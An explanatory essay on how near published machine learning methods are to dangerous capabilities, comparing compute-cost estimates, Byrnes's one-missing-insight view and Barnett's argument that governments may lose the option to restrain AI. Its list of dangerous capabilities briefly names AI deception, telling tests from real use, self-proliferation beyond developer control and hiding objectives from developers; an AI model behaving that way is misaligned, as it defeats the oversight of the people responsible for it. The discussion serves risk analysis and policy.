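# How close published machine learning methods may be to dangerous capabilities, and what safety controls for them could look like

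## What has been published, and what "close to dangerous" means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer systems learn abilities from data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. The best-known systems today, including the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, and researchers have described the main ideas behind them in papers that anyone can read. Developers have also put many finished models online for download. Researchers disagree about how close these published methods are to systems that could cause a catastrophe. Some think one new idea would be enough to build such a system. Others think the known ideas will be enough once computing power becomes cheap enough, and still others think nearly everyone outside a few companies remains far from being able to build one. The disagreement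 matters for policy because nobody can take back a method once it is published.

### The layers of a modern system

A neural network is a mathematical structure with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general systems, describes training as a long series of small changes to the weights that improve a numerical score on some task. The network's architecture specifies which calculations it performs and in what order. Language models use the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes the transformer in a short list of landmarks that starts with the neural networks of the 1950s and ends with human feedback in training (2022) and step-by-step reasoning during use (2024). Papers on every item are public.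 However, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters (individual weights) their largest models have, how much data went into them or how long training took.

Pretraining gives a language model most of its knowledge. A training program feeds the network text, up to tens of trillions of word fragments for the leading models, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next fragment better. This objective is simple and public, but most of the code that carries it out at scale has not been published. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, developers released 80 without their training code and four with open-source code.

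Companies guard their data even more closely. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose and found training data and training compute, the two critical inputs, among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many indicators and scored several companies for the first time. But some of it comes from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

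After pretraining, developers post-train the model. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. Published papers describe these methods in general terms, but companies disclose little about the examples or the instructions given to the people who wrote them. Engineers then build scaffolding, ordinary software that lets the finished model search the web, run code, keep notes and work through tasks with many steps. Secrecy matters least for scaffolding, because outsiders can write it for any model they can access.

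That leaves the weights. A developer can hold them on its own servers and sell access through a programming interface, which was the most common choice in 2025 (45 of the 95 models). Or it can publish them, and the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiered release, describes open-weight models as rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. An open model does not imply an open recipe: DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30 in the index of Wan and colleagues. At the top of the range, meanwhile, access is narrowing. CSET's notice of the TIME article *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes leading companies as increasingly restricting their most capable models, Claude Mythos among them, over possible misuse in cybersecurity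 and biology. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

So an outsider who wants to build a strong model from scratch starts with the architecture and the objective, but has to work out the data, settings and post-training tasks alone. These missing parts matter a lot. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI reports comparable results on several benchmarks and credits careful selection and cleaning of data. Evidently a non-profit can do some of this work without the leading developers' secrets, but perhaps not all of it. On AIME 2025, a mathematics test, OLMo 3 scored 78.1% while the other models in Stanford HAI's web summary scored above 91%.

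### Dangerous capabilities, and who draws the line

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable mass harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, drew up an early list with nine entries:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring or building weapons
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as telling a test from real use
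- self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its developer's control and keeps copies of itself running

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) defines extreme harm with examples such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or the outbreak of a war between states. It proposes, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its combined abilities would be enough to cause harm on that scale, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts on goals its developer never intended.

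Companies have since concentrated on a shorter list of dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. The policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some also cover autonomous replication, large-scale manipulation, or models that hide their real objectives from their developers.

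Developers set the thresholds themselves. Nine of the twelve policies define capability levels at which a model needs stronger protection. Public rules require such levels but don't specify them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use. The definitions therefore vary by company, and a model could meet one but not another. In the editions that METR compared, OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry begins where a model meaningfully helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's corresponding level applies when a model significantly helps people with basic technical training both make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Google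 DeepMind considers the expected harm that a model adds compared with a world without generative AI.

Barnett (2026) uses a much broader definition in *The Closing Window*, a study of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI later on. He calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that does, or if someone could modify it into either. This includes a model that is harmless in itself but good at AI research. How near the danger seems therefore depends partly on the definition used, and estimates that use different definitions do not really contradict each other.

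### Distance in ideas and distance in compute

A developer may fall short of a dangerous capability because it lacks an insight, meaning a new idea, or a new combination of known ideas, that gives much more capability for the same resources. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects an insight of the most radical kind, an undiscovered way of building AI that is very unlike today's language models and would need hardly any computing power by present standards. Other insights would change less. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the need for a new paradigm (a family of methods with a shared basic approach) as a matter of degree, and expects a human-level general system to keep neural networks and probably deep learning as well. Nobody can know in advance how long the search for a missing insight will take.

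Compute is easier to quantify. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, used to train it. AI21 Labs' figure from 2024 was 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a six followed by 23 zeros. When a developer gives no figure, the research group Epoch AI estimates one from the hardware and its use, or from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. One reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP costs roughly $200,000, and suggested that this is perhaps as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime.

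Whether such a sum is an obstacle depends on who pays it and what it buys. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. Running a model uses inference compute, which is a separate and continuing cost. An actor who could not afford to train a dangerous model could therefore still afford to run one if its weights became available.

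Better methods shorten the compute distance even if chip prices stay the same. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. Suppose a hypothetical capability needs 10^25 FLOP with the methods of the reference date. At $1 million per 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the training run costs nearly $7 million, so a small group with $1 million can't afford it. If published methods then become ten times as efficient, the group's 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP counts as 1.5 × 10^25 of effective compute, which is enough. A company with $100 million could already reach the capability, and the same methods raise its effective compute from 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27.

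Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the small group's gain the access effect and the company's gain the performance effect. In their model, the largest investor reaches each new capability first, and others follow after a diffusion lag as efficiency improves. The length of the lag depends heavily on the speed of improvement, for which Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Legal compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which rules apply, are normally measured in raw operations, so as methods improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold.

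The two distances also affect each other. Publishing an insight that made training a thousand times as efficient would immediately multiply everyone's effective compute by a thousand, and an actor who had been far from a dangerous capability for lack of money would suddenly be close to it.

### The argument for having controls ready

The case for concern can now stand as a short argument:

1. The methods are public.
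2. The gap that remains between these methods and a dangerous capability is small.
3. Someone will close the gap, perhaps without noticing the danger.
4. Nobody can recall a published method.
5. Therefore controls must be ready beforehand.

The way models are trained supports the second half of premise 3. Developers set an objective rather than choosing a model's abilities one by one, and they find out afterwards what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a developer could therefore produce skills in deception, cyber offence or weapons design without seeking them. The problem is worse for an open publication, because its author may never meet the people who scale the method up.

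Premise 4 is the hardest to deny, and it holds for trained models almost as firmly as for ideas. Barnett explains why copies of a model may survive an attempt to delete it. The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training spreads copies over many chips and saves checkpoints, and a developer could extract a copy from secure hardware more easily than an outside thief could. Even a government that had destroyed every copy could not prove this to a rival. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress, new paradigms, and the development or release of catastrophically dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, but he considers gaps in chip monitoring reversible.

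The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that controls prepared in advance would work. Byrnes doubts this for most current proposals. He expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train the dangerous system, in which case knowing the location of every giant data centre would help only a little.

He also disputes premise 1 as it stands. He thinks today's public methods will never lead to superintelligence, and that the decisive method is missing from the literature because nobody has found it. But he accepts the rest of the argument in a severe form. He thinks that once someone finds the method, reaching superintelligence will take little further work or compute, and that the discoverers will be used to putting their results online.

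Those who think that known methods need only cheaper compute accept premise 1. They think the gap in premise 2 is financial, already small for the richest developers and shrinking for everyone else. They object to the word "will" in premise 3. Barnett argues that governments could still prevent the training of such systems, because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. He wants governments to act early for the same reason.

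Sceptics object most to premise 2. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* points out that several rival architectures match the transformer without substantially exceeding it, and infers that most gains come from scale. Another sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models stall. On this view the withheld layers matter too, since an actor who has the papers but lacks the data, chips and practical experience is still far from dangerous capabilities. A sceptic could therefore accept premise 4 entirely but deny that controls need to reach far beyond the few developers who can train at the largest scale.

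## The view that one missing insight would be enough

Controls that reached only the largest developers would miss the danger if somebody could train a catastrophic system on a handful of chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, expects this to be possible. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a small group using a little-known method will build a superintelligence, meaning a system that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He guesses that this is 5 to 25 years away. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead expect a continuous path from today's language models to superintelligence.

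Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a much better and fairly simple learning algorithm exists. He separately claims that this algorithm will need little compute and little further work. He could be right about the algorithm but wrong about either of these claims.

### Hardware overhang

The worry about a sudden breakthrough is older than language models. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a forecast popular among AI pioneers such as Hans Moravec. The forecast was that cheap chips would exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, that somebody would write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually dispute the second step, because having fast enough hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software.

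*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of the same work, gives these critics some support. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspects that AI research is partly serial, because important ideas are rare and each experiment has to finish before anyone can build on its results. So 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

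What happens after the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was the obstacle. If it was hardware, the first system will use about as much computing power as its builders can afford, and they will need more chips to run more copies. If it was software, chips will have kept improving while researchers were stuck. Once researchers find the missing idea, its owners can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version, on existing machines. This surplus computing power is called a hardware overhang. Sandberg concludes that the transition would be relatively gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late, and finds it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. Salamon (2011) similarly argues that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI may run much faster than a human from the start.

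Language models fit this view less well, because they improved largely through more hardware, which is closer to the gradual case. But the data centres built for them could also be used for a later method that ran far more efficiently on the same chips. Byrnes expects that by the time such a method arrives, the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level systems at human speed.

Sandberg also saw that preparation would be difficult because institutions would need to build protections during a long period of disappointing progress, when the danger looks least likely and few people want to pay for them.

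Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden scenario, defended a related position in a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, who expects gradual progress. Yudkowsky granted that log-perplexity, a language model's average error in predicting unseen text, may fall smoothly as computing power grows. But nobody knew which level of error corresponded to which practical ability, so he thought people could not use the curve to predict when a dangerous ability would appear. Moravec had correctly forecast how much raw computing power a supercomputer would have around 2010, but nobody could work out from this when human-level AI would arrive.

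A weakness of this position is that it predicts little in advance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Foom & Doom 1*, notes that the sudden scenario implied almost nothing about how much would be invested in earlier AI systems, whereas the gradual one implied a great deal of investment. Investment has been massive, and he counts this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view, which is too little to move anyone who was very confident beforehand.

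Yudkowsky has put much weight on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Byrnes, however, thinks this could speed things up but isn't necessary, because a system good enough at AI research to improve itself would already be good at nearly everything else.

### What the brain proves

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that together run a more or less uniform learning algorithm starting from a random state. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. If one of the theories were complete and correct, programmers could use it to write software with all the cortex's abilities, including language, motor control and the invention of new science. Since nobody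 can do this, Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

His argument for simplicity comes from the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, which is less than a gigabyte of data, and it has to specify the rest of the body too. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet one brain design, without modification, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. The design must therefore be both compact and general. (The genome contains the rules for learning and hardly any of the knowledge that a person acquires, so it is better compared with the source code of a training program than with a model's weights.)

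A short algorithm can still be hard to find. One reader points out that twenty separate innovations would easily fit in the genome, and that each might take years of work. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful by itself. Researchers who found them one at a time would then build gradually improving systems, and the world would get some warning. Another reader replies that although engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines, someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

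Byrnes accepts that many parts may be necessary. He claims that language models would already be better at everything a system missing some of those parts could do, so such a system would attract little money or attention. This is consistent, but it makes the theory difficult to check, because the new method would look unimportant until it was almost finished.

Other readers doubt that the cortex holds a missing insight. One quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who has built models of the basal ganglia (deeper structures that help to select actions), thinks the cortex and the transformer both build a large predictive model of the world. He would look for the missing ingredient outside the cortex and expects future systems to be language models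 with some additions. Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know the mechanisms outside the cortex, such as learning from rewards, and use them where they help.

Nobody can settle this dispute without knowing how the cortex works, but the answer matters for control. If the missing insight is an addition to a language model, whoever has the strongest language model benefits first, and the largest developers keep much of their lead.

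The rival architectures RWKV, xLSTM, Mamba and Based only match the transformer, which shows that a new architecture alone gains little. This also seems to be evidence against a hidden better method, but it is much weaker evidence against a different way of learning. All four are language models trained to predict text, and one reader suggests that any bottleneck they share could come from that general approach. Byrnes mentions a case where the architecture did matter, a well-known 2020 paper on scaling in which transformers and an older type of network called the LSTM improved along different curves.

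Byrnes thinks language models are limited because they get nearly all their power from imitating human text. A model tends to produce a phrase in the context where it has seen it, whereas a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He therefore expects that imitation won't take models beyond existing human knowledge.

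One reader asks whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could go beyond this ceiling. Byrnes states flatly that neither this, scaffolding, nor more data will produce superintelligence, but he declines to argue for the claim in *Foom & Doom 1*. It is the least supported step of his case and, as he acknowledges, the one that events could refute soonest.

### One brain and one graphics card

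Byrnes expects a mature version of the new method to run on one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip also used for AI). He gives the calculation in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

The calculation starts from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computation from its parts. Neurons communicate by electrical spikes that pass through connections called synapses. Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike reaching a synapse. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and the high values give 10^17.

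Byrnes prefers the low end of each range. He thinks that 10^14 synapses is the better count and that one FLOP per spike is enough, because a synapse may be doing something close to simple logic. He then argues for reducing the estimate further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to simulate its neurons. Video game emulators illustrate the difference. In the 1990s, less faithful emulators on 25-megahertz machines could play games made for the Super Nintendo, a console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer who wanted to reproduce the console's circuits perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was about a thousand times faster than the console.

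Byrnes guesses the size of this last reduction without justifying it, and relies on that guess when he calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU of the time, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | Equivalent in RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | about 0.1 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 1.2 |
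| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | about 1,200 |
| Median of 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 3 × 10^17 | about 3,600 |

The forecasters were answering a question about a less demanding kind of AGI, as it would be five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects that some of them assumed there would be no important new algorithms. He himself gives a 75% chance that, about three years after the method became widely known, one gaming PC from early 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed. The first working version could need much more computing power.

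The comparison also wrongly treats all operations as equal. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the card reaches its top speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, which processes large, full grids of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most connections silent at any moment, and GPUs handle sparse computation much less efficiently.

Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a gaming card. He raised this to about 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new bound is several times the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the card, so it no longer follows that everything would fit, although he kept his headline estimate. Jacob Cannell, who has written his own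 estimates of brain computation, thinks that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly because of memory. Even then, Byrnes's conclusion would partly hold, because a medium-sized company could afford a thousand GPUs, though a hobbyist could not.

### The price of a lifetime of computation

Byrnes also thinks that a small group could train a system from scratch, not just run one. The human equivalent of this training is a childhood, taken here as twenty years, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a brain would perform 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. Carlsmith's full range gives 6.3 × 10^21 to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* offered 3 × 10^23 FLOP as a rough figure for a human lifetime, which is near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale.

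The reader's price of $200,000 is harder to confirm. According to Byrnes, anyone could rent eight A100s, then Nvidia's standard data-centre chip, for under $10 an hour in early 2023. Nvidia rates each chip at about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 270,000 chip-hours and cost up to $340,000. Real training runs are much slower, and at 40% of the rated speed the cost would be around $840,000. By 2025, when the reader was writing, the newer H100 offered about three times the speed for a higher rent. His figure is therefore plausible but probably a little low. He expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

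Byrnes's own figure is lower still, because he expects the new method to need 1,000 times less training compute than leading developers used in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so his figure is roughly 2 × 10^22. This would cost about $13,000 at the reader's price. Ten H100s running at full speed would need a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes predicts. He also claims that a researcher with a single gaming card could finish in "many months", but this doesn't follow from the same figure. At 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, the run would take more than seven years. The claim would hold only if the method needed about ten times less compute again or could use the card's faster matrix circuits.

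All these sums depend on the assumption that an artificial system learns as efficiently as a child, which no current method does. Byrnes notes that a competent 20-year-old engineer has used about 20 times as much brain computation growing up as one year of work takes. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If a year of work takes 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, training costs about $42,000 at the reader's price with a ratio of 20, and over $600 billion with a ratio of 300 million. The estimated running cost is the same in both cases. Byrnes thinks the difference matters less than it seems, because somebody would eventually leak the weights of an expensive model and others could modify them cheaply. But his scenario of a small group training a superintelligence from scratch depends on the low ratio.

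Another reader asks why a single lifetime is the right measure, when evolution needed a vast number of lives to produce the brain. Researchers would need far more computing power if they had to repeat that search by brute force. Byrnes answers that people have never found learning algorithms this way. They arrived at the main designs, from the earliest neural networks to the transformer, by thinking, running small experiments and puzzling over the results.

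### From toy model to superintelligence

Byrnes thinks the bottleneck in progress towards AGI is now these small experiments, in which researchers test toy models and share the results on arXiv, a free online archive of papers, and GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their methods may be in the same position as probabilistic programming is today, with a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts but little wider interest.

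Byrnes expects this obscurity to last until shortly before superintelligence. He estimates that getting from the method's first impressive result to superintelligence will require 0 to 30 person-years of research, which might take two years at most. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes reasons that a system that doesn't imitate people has to reach human understanding on its own, and that whatever gets it that far will take it further. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. Getting a program of this type to play as well as a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little.

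Greenblatt disagrees. He notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet reaching today's models took many years. He also reads the history of games differently, since chess and Go programs took years to pass through the range of human skill. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

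Greenblatt's main objection is that a worse version of the new method would come first. Suppose it was 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Training it would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or $200 million at the reader's price, which only a large developer could pay. Greenblatt expects somebody to use such a version on a big cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine the early version with language models, which would make the transition even more gradual.

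Byrnes doubts that the combination would help, because he thinks imitation would interfere with understanding. He also asks what could keep the new method from becoming superintelligent for years after it began to do impressive things. Greenblatt answers that getting the method from 1,000 times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient would itself take a long research programme.

Large gains of this kind are probably possible. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after AI systems take over AI research. The range comes from a simulation with assumed inputs, and it describes the total of many improvements made largely by AI systems. It is consistent with Byrnes's factor of 1,000, but it doesn't make it likely that a single human idea will produce a gain that large.

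Greenblatt puts the chance of the extreme scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has built powerful AI, at about 3%. Byrnes allows up to two years for that transition, so the 3% isn't an estimate for his whole claim. Greenblatt gives about 10% to a broader scenario, in which a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

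### Why nobody would have found it already

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that if a simple idea were worth trillions of dollars, somebody should have found it by now. Byrnes concedes part of this, agreeing that technologies with extreme profit potential have rarely had sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

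The suitcase and the bat are weak examples, since neither problem attracted much money or talent. Bitcoin is a somewhat better example, because it needed no new kind of machine and became very valuable. The chain reaction could not have come much earlier, since physicists first had to understand the nucleus. Byrnes thinks this supports his view, because AI may also depend on a missing piece of understanding.

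Byrnes also cites the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have still not proved, although a proof has long promised $1 million and lasting fame. His other example is from statistics, where researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He admits that billions of dollars might have settled the Riemann Hypothesis, but he doesn't think anyone can be sure.

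He still considers the cortex the best reply, since it shows that important insights about learning are missing. It does show that something is left to find, but not that the search is nearly over, and neuroscientists have long failed to explain the cortex, which is a reason to expect a longer wait. Sandberg's serial bottleneck would explain why spending more money has not ended the search. Incentives may also explain some of the delay, since a new method will struggle to get funding until it can do something that language models can't.

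These explanations make an imminent discovery less likely, but they give little reason to worry less about a late one. If Shulman and Sandberg are right, each year of delay adds to the stock of chips that could run the method once somebody publishes it.

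## The view that known methods need only cheaper compute

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, has a similar fear to Byrnes's, but his scenario doesn't depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. He argues that leading companies could soon build a catastrophically dangerous model just by continuing to make their models more capable. If he is right, most of what separates a smaller actor from such a model is the price of computing power, which falls every year. He can't say how much compute the first dangerous model will need, and he admits that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained.

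### How governments could lose the option to stop

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes systems that could help build a catastrophic one, so a model could meet it just by being good at AI research. Barnett expects strong incentives to build this kind of model, because its danger is less obvious.

*The Closing Window* describes a hypothetical plan in which governments ban training above some amount of compute, gather the world's AI chips into monitored data centres and check on one another. It then lists fifteen developments, called pathways, that could make the plan costly or impossible, and assesses how hard each would be to reverse.

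| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing an autonomous one | | |
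| Politics | | Public support for AI and dependence on it; geopolitical changes | Company influence; refusal of international checks; weak enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements. The five pathways he considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or files, which people can copy. Governments couldn't make researchers forget a method, whereas they could collect scattered chips, although doing so would be politically very difficult.

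Barnett also marks which pathways can cause others. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, and that development can then lead to the model's release. Prevention therefore has to work before such a model exists, and Barnett sees no clear warning sign that a government could use to judge how much time is left.

If algorithms become efficient enough, one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would be useless. Byrnes expects a single discovery to make this possible. Barnett thinks many ordinary improvements could also do so, and he considers a dramatically more efficient paradigm more speculative.

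### Who gains when compute goes further

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown attribute the falling price of AI performance to two kinds of improvement. Better chips provide more arithmetic operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same number of operations. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

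On a graph of performance against investment, progress shifts the whole curve. The access effect is the horizontal size of that shift, or how much less money a given level of performance now costs. The performance effect is the vertical size of the same shift, or how much more performance the same money now buys.

By the time an individual can afford a given capability, the largest investor has far stronger ones. If the capability is dangerous, that investor probably has some time to warn others and build defences, perhaps with its stronger models.

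This lead is worth less in some fields than in others. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from further investment and everyone else catches up. If performance at a dangerous task levels off in the same way, defenders may have no better model than attackers. Even a much better model may not help where attack is easier than defence. For example, a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

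Large investors may not be the first to develop dangerous capabilities, because a specialised biological model could become dangerous on a small budget. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train the language model GPT-3.

The access effect matters most for Barnett's argument. The performance effect helps a company that wants to stay ahead, but it does not help a government that wants to keep a certain capability out of everyone's hands.

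### Cheaper training

More efficient training is the simplest way for a known method to become practical. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives filtering training data as one example of an innovation that reduces the compute needed for a given capability.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 and costs 600 times less to train. Some of that saving may come from cheaper chips. The post's author, who disclaims expertise in the field, doubts that training efficiency has improved exponentially. GPT-2 is weak by present standards, so the example shows that large savings happen, but not that the most capable models will become cheaper equally fast.

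### Getting more from a finished model

Post-training can add capability without repeating pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to compare such gains. It measures each gain by the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If an improved model trained with *C* operations matches an unimproved one trained with *C′*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

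In one case from the survey, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% of the compute from the smaller model's original training. Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original compute.

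These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. For example, training a model on human feedback improved its ability to follow instructions as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it gave no improvement on many other language tests.

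A later study measured a broader technique, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, the first such model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Using the scores of other OpenAI models, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Similar comparisons gave multiples from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

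The gain was large, and only about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable data showed essentially no improvement. But the researchers had to guess which models were true predecessors of which, and benchmarks over-represent tasks with checkable answers, where this training works best. They also attribute about half of the gain to longer reasoning when the model runs, which leaves about half for the training itself. The training's share may be smaller still, because even with extended thinking off, the reasoning-trained model in their calculation wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor.

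Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers more directly. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a small model trained on a larger model's detailed explanations improved as much as if it had been trained with about ten times the compute, for an extra cost of about 2.5%. Developers also distill their own models. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on outputs from an early version of its own reasoning model.

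Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher that already has the ability, so it helps other developers catch up with the most capable models more than it improves on those models. Keeping a model's weights secret also protects less when distillation is possible, because customers who buy access to the model can train their own on its outputs. Benchmark scores aren't enough to establish how much of a teacher's dangerous skill a student would learn.

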